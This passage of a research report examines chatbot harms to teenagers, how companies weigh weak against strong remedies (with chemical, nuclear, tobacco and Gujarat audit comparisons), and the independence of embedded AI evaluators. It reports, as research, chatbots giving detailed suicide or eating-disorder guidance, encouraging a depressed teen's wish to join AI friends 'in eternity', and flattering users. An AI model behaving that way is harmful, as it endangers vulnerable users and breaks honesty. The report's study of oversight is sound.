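Earlier and smaller studies also found large differences. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) tested models on 2,160 scenarios based on real cases. It found that 86.7% of GPT-5's replies improved the situation, compared with 57.2% for Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* tested ten therapy and companion chatbots. All ten responded to explicit talk of suicide or violence, but three supported a depressed girl's wish to join her AI friends "in eternity".

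Testers disagree about what makes a good reply to a user in crisis. *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs in Response to High-Risk Mental Health* (2025) gave Claude the highest score, 0.88 out of 1, partly because it invited users to keep talking. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) cites research that criticised another model for inviting further conversation less often as signs of suicide risk increased. The Youth AI Safety Institute, however, treated an invitation to keep talking as a fault when it replaced a referral. A reply could reasonably do both, by giving a hotline number and continuing the conversation until the person calls. A test that scores only one could lead a company to neglect the other.

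### People pretending to be teenagers

Adults played the teenagers in the institute's tests, and language models played them in the tests by Mock and Liao and their colleagues. Real teenagers may give fewer details, joke about their distress or leave after two messages. Clinicians rated Mock and colleagues' simulator "very realistic" in seven of 12 assessments. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) instead used more than 2,000 messages from 12 existing sets of mental health conversations. This reduces the need to invent what a user would write, but the messages can't change in response to the chatbot's answers.

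Researchers choose situations that are dangerous or hard to recognise, so the failure rates in these tests don't measure how often chatbots fail in ordinary use. A 52% failure rate, for example, doesn't mean that chatbots fail half the teenagers who use them. Estimating how many people are affected would require knowing how often each situation arises, and only the companies have those records. The tests are better at finding specific faults, such as a parent's setting that turns off when "@study" is deleted, because showing that a fault exists doesn't require a representative sample.

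Most of the evidence therefore concerns whether a remedy exists and whether it functions. The Youth AI Safety Institute found, for example, that eating disorder alerts started working 23 days after OpenAI announced them. It could not measure how many families use the alerts, because it linked the accounts itself. Before testing began, the institute had warned in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls don't help most families, because those families don't understand or adopt them. If that holds for ChatGPT, most teenagers would not be covered by the alerts even when they work. Testers also can't tell how many teenagers change the time zone to escape Quiet Hours, or what parents do when they get an alert.

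Researchers can survey real users without a company's permission. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports that 14.7% of 3,466 American adolescents surveyed said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That is much higher than the refusals in the ChatGPT for Teens test would suggest, but the survey covered chatbots in general and relied on memory and on each teenager's idea of encouragement. Repeated surveys could show whether such reports become less common. To find out whether an alert or a hotline helped, researchers would have to follow teenagers who received one and compare them with similar teenagers who didn't, and they can't identify either group without the company's data.

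## Why do companies build weak remedies, and when do they build strong ones?

Companies tend to build weak remedies when a strong one would cost them more revenue than it would save in lawsuits, regulation and lost trust. They are more likely to build strong ones when someone can make them pay for the harm, or when the strong remedy is cheap. The best evidence comes from chemical pollution and nuclear power, and OpenAI's record fits the pattern only partly.

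### A simple model

A remedy affects a company's income in three ways. It reduces revenue, and a more effective remedy usually reduces it more, because cutting harmful use tends to cut total use. It earns goodwill when the company announces it, before anyone knows whether it works. It also lowers the company's expected legal costs, but only if it reduces harm.

gain from a remedy = goodwill − lost revenue + (probability of having to pay for the harm × liability avoided)

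Suppose a company faces a possible liability of $2 billion. A strong remedy would remove all of it, and a weak one would remove none. The amounts below are invented and are in millions of dollars.

| | Weak remedy | Strong remedy, 5% chance of having to pay | Strong remedy, 30% chance of having to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Cost | −10 | −300 | −300 |
| Expected legal saving | 0 | 100 | 600 |
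| Net gain | 40 | −150 | 350 |

If the company has a 5% chance of having to pay for the harm, it does best with the weak remedy. At that chance, $2 billion of harm counts for only $100 million in its calculations, and users bear the rest. At 30%, the company does best with the strong remedy, and at 14.5% the two are equal. Goodwill doesn't affect this choice as long as both remedies earn the same amount of it. It only makes a weak remedy more attractive than doing nothing.

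Exposing a weak remedy can stop a company from building it without leading the company to build a strong one. If an outside test showed that the weak remedy didn't work and wiped out the goodwill it earned, the company would lose $10 million by building it. But at 5% it would still lose $150 million on the strong one, so it would build neither. Goodwill alone could change that only if the public could recognise a strong remedy and valued it at more than $200 million.

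Delay also favours weak remedies. If the company expects to pay in ten years and discounts future money at 8% a year, a $2 billion payment is equivalent to about $926 million today. Even with a 30% chance of having to pay, the company then gains only $28 million from the strong remedy, less than from the weak one. Individual managers may not look ten years ahead. Instagram managers feared having to explain a fall in engagement, and the proposal to turn on "Take a Break" by default failed. An owner with other aims may calculate differently, which could be one reason Norway's state-owned gambling operator accepted a mandatory loss limit.

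### Voluntary action that heads off a law

The threat of regulation works much like the threat of a lawsuit, except that a company can sometimes remove it by making limited voluntary improvements. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) built an economic model of this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. Consumers who want a law have to spend time and money campaigning for it, so companies can discourage them by improving just enough that the campaign is no longer worthwhile.

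Suppose a law would be worth $100 million to consumers, but campaigning for it would cost them $30 million. Their net gain would be $70 million, so a company can avoid the law by voluntarily offering them a remedy worth slightly more than that. Consumers lose nothing by accepting, provided they can tell what the remedy is worth. If they believe it is worth slightly more than $70 million and it is really worth $5 million, accepting it leaves them $65 million worse off than campaigning for the law would have.

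Maxwell and colleagues also examined releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a sign of how likely new regulation was. They found that companies cut their releases when regulation became more likely. The measure is indirect, because places with many conservationists may differ in other ways too. If the finding is right, a threatened law can reduce harm before it passes.

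Weak remedies may be enough to reduce demand for strict regulation. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, published in the *American Political Science Review*, describes experiments in which relatively modest voluntary environmental programs made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek much stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

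### Responsible Care

In 1989 the American chemical industry's trade association launched a program of that kind, Responsible Care, and required all its members to adopt it. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and most Americans didn't distinguish between chemical companies.

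The program had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, pointed out that the codes required certain practices but set no pollution targets. One code required "ongoing reduction" of waste, which a company could satisfy by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to verify it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

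King and Lenox tested whether members polluted less, using the reports that factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. The data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's releases with the amount expected for its size and type of production.

Companies in the program started out dirtier than others in their sectors, then cut their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. King and Lenox were cautious about concluding that the program made members worse, because the difference lost statistical significance once they controlled for fixed differences between companies or plants. That stricter test relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily have missed an effect. The data give much better support to the more modest conclusion that membership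 didn't speed up improvement.

The industry as a whole improved faster after 1990, but members of the program improved no faster than they had before. King and Lenox suggested that the program may have helped indirectly by drawing the attention of critics and neighbours to companies outside it. Or compulsory reporting, which began in 1987, may have put pressure on all companies.

Part of the problem is that the members shared a reputation. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains that the whole industry suffers when self-regulation fails, which tempts each company to leave the effort to others. A voluntary program can also attract poor performers that want its good name. The trade association, the American Chemistry Council, now requires outside audits to confirm that companies have met the program's requirements, according to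 its *Driving Safety & Sustainability for the Chemical Industry*. Such audits show that a company follows the required practices, but not that it pollutes less.

The two studies of toxic releases are compatible. Companies cut pollution when a law seemed likely, but a promise without penalties had no visible effect on the companies that made it.

### The argument over remedies aimed at individuals

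User-side remedies suit a company that has little incentive to fix a harm, because they are visible and usually cost little revenue. Chater and Loewenstein describe a pattern that they think recurs across industries. Companies present a problem as one of personal responsibility, and behavioural scientists help design remedies for individuals. These remedies raise hopes that taxes and regulation can be avoided, but their results are disappointing, and the companies meanwhile keep lobbying over the rules.

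Their leading example is the oil company BP, which promoted the idea of a personal "carbon footprint" in the early 2000s. Nearly 300,000 people completed its online calculator in 2004. Campaigners, news organisations and governments then made their own calculators, all of which directed attention to what households could do about climate change.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who has worked on regulation in the US government, called this a conspiracy theory in a reply published with the article. He doubted that anyone could blame BP's calculator for the lack of a carbon tax. He had worked on well over 2,000 regulations and knew of no case in which a remedy for individuals had stopped a systemic one. He thought such remedies, if anything, alert policymakers to a problem. He also dismissed experiments in which hearing about a nudge reduced support for a tax, because survey answers don't show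 what happens in real policymaking.

In *Where next for behavioral public policy?* (2023), Chater and Loewenstein answered that their account requires no conspiracy, because each company can work out for itself that promoting personal responsibility serves its interests. They contrasted social problems that persist because nobody knows what would work, though everyone wants a solution, with those that persist because someone profits from them, though the solution is fairly well known. They thought tobacco clearly belonged to the second kind, because it was obvious early on that taxes and bans would reduce smoking.

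Sunstein's experience is useful evidence, but an official may never hear of regulations that nobody proposed because a voluntary program seemed to be enough. The experiments in the *American Political Science Review* included officials and tested programs run by companies, so they fit this dispute better than the studies of nudges do. They still can't show how often a voluntary program has prevented a law, and BP's influence is harder to establish than its motives.

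The economist Richard Thaler, who wrote *Nudge* with Sunstein, objected that some remedies aimed at individuals work very well. British law requires employers to enrol their workers in a pension but lets the workers leave, and only about 8% do. This is good evidence that defaults work, but it comes from a case where companies had to provide the default. A law could similarly require AI companies to turn on a chatbot's safety settings by default and let users turn them off.

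Thaler also argued that researchers can test only what they are given permission to try, so weak results may mean that the interventions tested were too mild. Technology companies have the same constraint, since a safety team needs approval to test a stronger default. The psychologists Gregory Walton and David Yeager replied that a small average effect can hide large differences between people and settings. This could be true of break reminders, and a company's records could show whom they help.

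### OpenAI and "Code Orange"

OpenAI had an early and fairly easy chance to act. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's language model, and many of its users fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff disagreed about whether to allow such uses. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users had been foreseen.

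By 2025 the harmful use was in OpenAI's own main product, where a strong remedy would cost the company far more. OpenAI had tracked how often people used ChatGPT since early 2023, when some staff still questioned why that mattered. In April 2025, as the first section described, it released the flattering HH version despite the concerns of the team responsible for tone. Engineers later found that they had given too much weight in training to conversations users liked. Users' preference for flattery had helped to produce HH, and it also made HH score well in user tests.

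The legal risk then rose. A California teenager, Adam Raine, killed himself in April after months of discussing suicide with ChatGPT, and his parents sued in August. By November OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, and The New York Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Over the same months the company released GPT-5, introduced parental controls, began searching chats for signs of suicide risk and retrained the model again. The theoretical model predicts this kind of response when a company becomes more likely to have to pay.

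But lawsuits can't explain all of it. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, presented his team's work on vulnerable users to colleagues in June, before the Raines sued. Afterwards employees told him how much the work mattered to them, and some described the difficulties of relatives and friends. The simple model leaves out people who want to prevent harm for its own sake, and OpenAI already had such people working on the problem.

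In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and gave staff the goal of increasing daily active users by 5%. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users.

The episode is good evidence that OpenAI's managers saw that the safer model was hurting the business and wanted to make up the loss. It doesn't show that they decided to make ChatGPT less safe, because a company can also attract users with better search, faster answers or new features. OpenAI also released an update that month to improve replies to people in distress. A company spokesperson said OpenAI aims for "healthy engagement" and looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful.

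OpenAI then let customers choose a friendlier personality. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI considered feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1 scored lower in OpenAI's own safety tests, which is consistent with the company trading safety for appeal. But GPT-5.2 improved on those scores, so a model can apparently become warmer without becoming less safe.

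Turley's message also shows how competition raises the cost of a strong remedy. Suppose $200 million of the $300 million cost in the example comes from users who would leave for a competitor's chatbot. If every company had to adopt the same remedy, those users could not switch to a less restricted product, and the cost would fall to $100 million. Even with only a 5% chance of liability, the strong remedy would then gain the company $50 million, slightly more than the weak one would. A company can therefore sincerely support a common rule and still refuse to adopt the strong remedy alone.

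### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI also gave up a product that some users loved. It had kept GPT-4o for paying customers after the protests of August 2025, but in January 2026 it announced that it would retire the model on 13 February. Users protested again. During a live podcast with Altman, a host said thousands of messages about the model were arriving in the chat. This time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

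This suggests that OpenAI does not always give in to its most attached users. It had given in to them six months earlier, and people who pay for a subscription to keep one model are likely to be loyal customers. The newer models also had more safeguards to detect possible health concerns and discourage the kind of relationship these users had formed.

OpenAI gave up little, however, because by its own count only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day. Altman had said in August that the company would consider how many people used the model when deciding how long to keep it, so low demand may explain the decision just as well as safety does. In the simple model, a strong remedy that costs less than $110 million is a better choice than the weak one even if the chance of liability is only 5%. The retirement therefore shows that OpenAI will accept some anger from users, but it is little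 evidence of what the company would do if the safer choice drove away a large share of them. Character.AI gave up proportionally more when it ended open-ended chats for minors, after families had blamed it for teenagers' deaths.

### Why nuclear operators inspect one another

The best-known case of successful self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the American companies that ran nuclear plants set up to inspect every plant. They had founded it by the end of 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down that March.

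INPO sends a team of about 20 people to each plant every two years. Many are engineers on loan from other operators, who know what a badly run plant looks like. The institute grades each plant from 1 to 5, and its president reveals the grades to the companies' chief executives in a private meeting, where those whose plants have poor grades have to explain themselves. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), includes INPO's account of its own work in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). INPO has a budget of about $110 million and a staff of roughly 375, and it expected to borrow another 650 people from the industry for short assignments in 2025.

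The operators had a strong reason to accept this. Rees called his study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, and the title fits, since an accident at the worst plant could have closed the best one. The danger was financial as well as political. Devanney explains in a blog post that a federal law on nuclear liability in effect made the plants insure one another, so a careless operator could cost all the others money.

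Insurance gave nuclear operators an immediate financial reason to prevent accidents. The industry's shared insurer sees INPO's evaluations, and a plant's grade affects what its operator pays for coverage. A company that neglects safety therefore loses money now, even if no accident ever happens. This removes much of the advantage that weak remedies have when the consequences of neglect are delayed.

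INPO also has the backing of a regulator, the NRC. If INPO learns that a company has broken federal rules and hasn't reported it, it must make sure the NRC finds out. In the 1980s INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on the job. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down, INPO criticised the owner's recovery plan, and several senior executives lost their jobs.

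People disagree about how much the regulator matters. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to chief executives' involvement and tough but private peer reviews, rather than federal authority or penalties. Ellis, a former head of INPO, also listed chief executives' engagement first among five reasons for its success, though he included insurance rates under another reason, accountability. William Reilly, who co-chaired the federal inquiry into the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, called INPO "an important safety complement to - not a substitute for - government", according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

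Reilly's view is more convincing. Peer pressure is probably the main day-to-day influence on nuclear companies, but they know that the NRC can close a plant and the insurer can charge more. Chemical executives also met regularly and tried to shame poor performers, and the public judged their companies together, as it did nuclear companies. But without outside checks or penalties, their Responsible Care program produced no measurable benefit among its members.

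The evidence that INPO improved safety is weaker than INPO's reputation suggests. A year after Three Mile Island, American reactors ran about 60% of the time, and by 2010 the figure had been above 90% for three years. Emergency shutdowns also became much rarer. But running time measures reliability rather than safety, and the NRC changed its oversight over the same decades. Every operator joined INPO, so researchers have no group of non-members to compare, as King and Lenox had for chemicals. INPO also keeps its reports on individual plants confidential, which may encourage frankness but prevents the public from checking them.

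AI companies lack most of these conditions. If ChatGPT harms someone, its users can move to Gemini or Claude, so a competitor may gain from the failure. Nuclear operators all faced the risk of a single catastrophe that nobody could overlook, whereas harm from chatbots falls on scattered individuals and often stays private. A serious enough scandal could still damage the whole AI industry. Until companies expect such a scandal, they have less reason than nuclear operators did to let competitors' engineers inspect their work.

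### How far does the tobacco comparison reach?

The biggest difference between cigarettes and chatbots is how much revenue a company would lose by adopting a strong remedy. Smoking harms regular smokers in general, so a tobacco company that prevented the harm would have lost most of its business. By OpenAI's estimates, about 0.2% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania or seemed unusually attached to the chatbot. If all of them left, OpenAI would lose about 0.2% of its revenue, assuming they brought in as much money per person as other users. Even if they brought in ten times as much, it would lose only about 2%.

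The company probably loses more when a remedy puts off users who were not at risk. Many people who were not harmed liked the flattering version of ChatGPT, and a change that protects a few users may make the product less pleasant for everyone. OpenAI can reduce this loss by detecting which users are in danger and changing the replies only for them, which a cigarette company could not do. Chatbots also help people study, write and program, so the number of users driven away would be a poor measure of a remedy's success.

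A company can also change a chatbot very quickly. OpenAI decided to withdraw HH two days after releasing it, while Purdue took years to replace OxyContin. The same speed lets a company weaken a remedy as easily as it introduced it. Companies can also measure a chatbot's effects sooner. Lung cancer takes decades to appear, but a company can see within days how a new model changes people's conversations, if it looks for distress as well as return visits.

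AI executives have also talked about danger in a way that tobacco executives did not. In December 1953, the heads of several cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts this with AI company leaders who have warned that their technology could end civilisation. He argues that these warnings served their interests by drawing politicians' attention away from harms already happening and making the companies look like the only ones able to control the technology. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, presents the same cynical reading as one possible interpretation.

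Kayser-Bril's main evidence of bad faith is that some executives called for a pause in building new language models in March 2023 and then didn't pause. But a company that stops alone falls behind its competitors, so a sincere executive might have done the same. Kayser-Bril offers no internal documents like those that revealed the tobacco companies' intentions, and he writes that the executives probably saw the power of the message without planning it together. An executive who is honest about a future catastrophe can also be evasive about a teenager's chats today. OpenAI's published estimates of psychosis and attachment are better evidence of candour than any warning about extinction, because they describe harm linked to its current product.

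The comparison with tobacco holds up well in other respects. AI companies that depend on subscriptions and advertising need people to come back, and Code Orange shows how quickly that need can become urgent. These companies also fund much of the research on their own products. Hiscott cites a 2020 study that found 88% of AI faculty at a few leading universities had received money from large technology companies or worked for them at some point. This doesn't prove that the research is biased, but tobacco companies used research funding to cast doubt on the harm they caused.

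Researchers may have less access to data about chatbots than they had about cigarettes. Without a tobacco company's permission, they could measure nicotine by-products in smokers' blood, count deaths from lung cancer and send a teenager into a shop to see if it would sell them a packet. They can also question a chatbot without permission, but only the company has the chatbot's conversations with people in distress, and even it usually doesn't know what those people did next.

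## What makes an outside check on a company independent?

An outside check is independent when the company being tested can't influence the result through money or by controlling who does the evaluation, what they ask, what evidence they see or what they report. None of the current checks on AI companies described below meets that standard while also giving evaluators access to the company's internal data. Testers who pose as teenagers choose their own questions and publish what they like, but they see only what any user sees. Evaluators who work inside the companies see far more, but the companies set the terms of their work.

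Independence has six parts, each of which an outsider can ask about:

1. Who pays the evaluator, and could a harsh report cost it money?
2. Who picks the evaluator?
3. Who sets the questions?
4. What data and systems does the evaluator see?
5. Who can stop, delay or edit the report?
6. Does a bad result have consequences?

A company may need to control only one of these. Hiscott mentions reports that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of a model, rather than the version it released, to a public benchmark (a standardised test of AI models). If so, Meta didn't need to influence the questions or the published scores, because the benchmark wasn't testing the released version.

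### When polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to both the plant and the state regulator.

The plants hired and paid the auditors themselves. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certification for false reports. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees, and plants paid 24,000 on average. Some auditors reportedly sold reports for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. At those prices, many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

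Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. They took all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and randomly moved 233 of them to the new system. The other 240 kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

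- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

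To check the accuracy of audits under the old system, the researchers also sent the college staff to some of the plants that had kept it. In 29% of audits at those plants, auditors had falsely reported pollution as below the legal limit, often giving a figure just under it. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or 80%, to about 6%.

The plants also polluted less. Few studies of auditing measure the harm itself, but this one included a separate pollution survey about six months after the last audits. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new system. If readings follow a bell curve, that would move a plant from the 50th percentile of pollution to about the 42nd. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

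The same audit firm reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't its customer. Nine firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both the old and new systems at once, so the new system didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that each change depends on the others. A randomly assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody rechecked the readings, and an auditor facing rechecks could still profit from a reputation for leniency if plants chose their own auditors.

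Rechecking one reading in five deters habitual cheating more than it deters a single lie. One false reading has an 80% chance of not being rechecked. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has an independent 20% chance of being rechecked, the chance that at least one is rechecked is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

### What may not carry over to chatbots

Duflo and colleagues warned that their results might not apply to other industries, and chatbots differ from factories in ways that make rechecking harder. A laboratory can compare a water sample with a legal limit, but the clinicians who graded ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI often disagreed, so two honest evaluators could reach different results. A chatbot may also answer the same prompt differently each time, and its maker may replace the model between the test and the recheck. Rechecking would work better for simple facts, such as whether a parental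 alert arrived and how long it took.

Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity. Plants under the new system apparently reduced their pollution because they expected the regulator to see more reliable reports. A reliable report on a chatbot may have less effect if nobody with similar powers reads it.

Gujarat also had enough auditors to make random assignment meaningful, with 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second. If only a handful of evaluators can assess the most advanced AI models, each will probably deal with the same few companies repeatedly. Gujarat's auditors could also take their own samples at a plant, but an evaluator can't see how ChatGPT treats real users in distress unless OpenAI shares its records.

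### Two uses of tobacco money

After their leaders met at the Plaza Hotel in 1953, the cigarette companies set up a research committee that later became the Council for Tobacco Research. It gave grants to respected scientists, and an advisory board of outside scientists reviewed applications. But much of the research was on the general biology of cancer and could produce good science for decades without settling whether cigarettes caused the disease. Company lawyers also selected "special projects" that could help the industry in court, without the board's review, as Judge Gladys Kessler described in her 2006 ruling against the companies.

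Tobacco companies paid for "truth", a campaign that attacked their industry and was associated with less youth smoking. The 1998 settlement required them to finance the American Legacy Foundation, which ran the campaign, but they didn't appoint its board. Organisations of state governors, attorneys general and legislators chose six of the 11 directors, and those six chose the rest. The foundation could therefore run advertisements that no tobacco company would have approved.

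The companies still kept some influence. The settlement forbade the foundation from vilifying them, and Lorillard used that clause to challenge the foundation's advertisements until Delaware's Supreme Court ruled against Lorillard in 2006. The settlement also guaranteed the largest payments for public education only through 2003. Later payments, which depended on the companies' share of the cigarette market, stopped.

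Both organisations depended on tobacco money, so control explains their different behaviour better than the source of the funds does. Hiscott notes that studies have found industry funding to be strongly correlated with conclusions that favour the industry. But a company that pays for research usually also chooses which research to pay for, so it is hard to separate the effect of money from the effect of control in these correlations. A fund for testing AI remedies could safely take AI companies' money if the companies had no say in how it was spent and no way to stop paying.

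### Who checks the AI companies, and on what terms?

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their offices. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations then signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on what would make such evaluators credible. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control, the same access as highly privileged employees and no payment that depends on their findings. They also want evaluators to be protected from retaliation, including through funding that continues after an unflattering report. The letter would let companies remove sensitive material from a report, but only for limited reasons and a limited time.

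Two arrangements followed. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun work with "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares these arrangements with three other kinds of check.

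| Check | Who pays | Who picks the evaluator and its questions | What the evaluator sees | Who can change the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youth AI Safety Institute | Philanthropy and industry, including makers of some products it rates | The institute | What a user or parent sees | Only the institute, by its own account |
| METR at Anthropic | METR takes no fee; Anthropic provides equipment and workspace | Anthropic chose METR, which does its own risk assessments | Internal tools and information, much as an employee would | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require narrow redactions |
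| OpenAI's four assessors | METR and Transluce take no fee | OpenAI chose them and agrees the scope with each | Selected models, records and staff | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Company-appointed wellbeing council | The company runs it | The company | What the company shares | Usually the company |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | The government and the institute | Public models, plus what companies share | Depends on the agreement |

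The Youth AI Safety Institute has an obvious conflict of interest because it takes industry money, but it still rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk and called on OpenAI to stop marketing it. That is some evidence that the money doesn't determine its ratings, though it might still treat a donor more gently. Readers could better judge its independence if they knew how much each company gives and whether a company can withdraw its money after a bad rating.

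METR's arrangement with Anthropic leaves it free to disagree. Six METR employees work in the company's offices (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026) and can publish without Anthropic's consent (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). METR soon used that freedom in its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

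However, the public couldn't see much of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions and say where the redactions mattered, so readers knew what kind of evidence was missing. But METR also said much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders could not choose between them.

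Redaction rights don't always matter this much. Earlier in 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Money is only one possible source of pressure. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), a blog post published a month before the new team's arrival, argued that METR is not. It quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Accountants would generally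 have to step aside if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Gyges also argued that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

The objection about authority is the most serious. METR's November review shows that METR can criticise Anthropic publicly, but METR can't make the company act on the criticism. Anthropic can also decline to renew METR's access. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they assess. A team that needs the company's permission to see anything depends on it operationally, even if it takes no fee.

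The prospect of being invited back can influence an evaluator even if nobody makes a threat. Suppose a company invites a lenient evaluator back 90% of the time after each assessment and a harsh one 70% of the time. The lenient evaluator can expect nine further assessments (0.9 ÷ 0.1), and the harsh one only about two (0.7 ÷ 0.3). Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, can't prevent this. Bak-Coleman also says the standard's conflict-of-interest rules overlook recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, and let an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. These gaps don't prove that any particular evaluation is biased. Random assignment, as in Gujarat, would remove much of the pressure because the company would no longer decide whom to invite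 back.

OpenAI's assessors have less freedom than METR has at Anthropic. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to that. During the six-week pilot, OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people above the company's managers can at least read them.

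Apollo Research has placed six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that they can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and if it refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can tell the public that it refused.

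Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. This gap is significant because the messages could reveal doubts about a safety tool that never reach the official documents. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

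Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible assessors, but concludes that it has not kept Altman's promise. Both judgements seem fair. Goodfire's role is the least like an audit, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make models safer. That may be useful, but it does little to help outsiders check the company.

Wellbeing councils are even weaker outside checks, because the company chooses the members and decides whether to follow their advice. The advice can still be frank. For instance, OpenAI's wellbeing advisers warned it against an erotic mode, The Decoder reported. De and colleagues found that AI companies' safety documents often present governance as a matter for internal committees, which makes the companies look responsible while limiting outside oversight.

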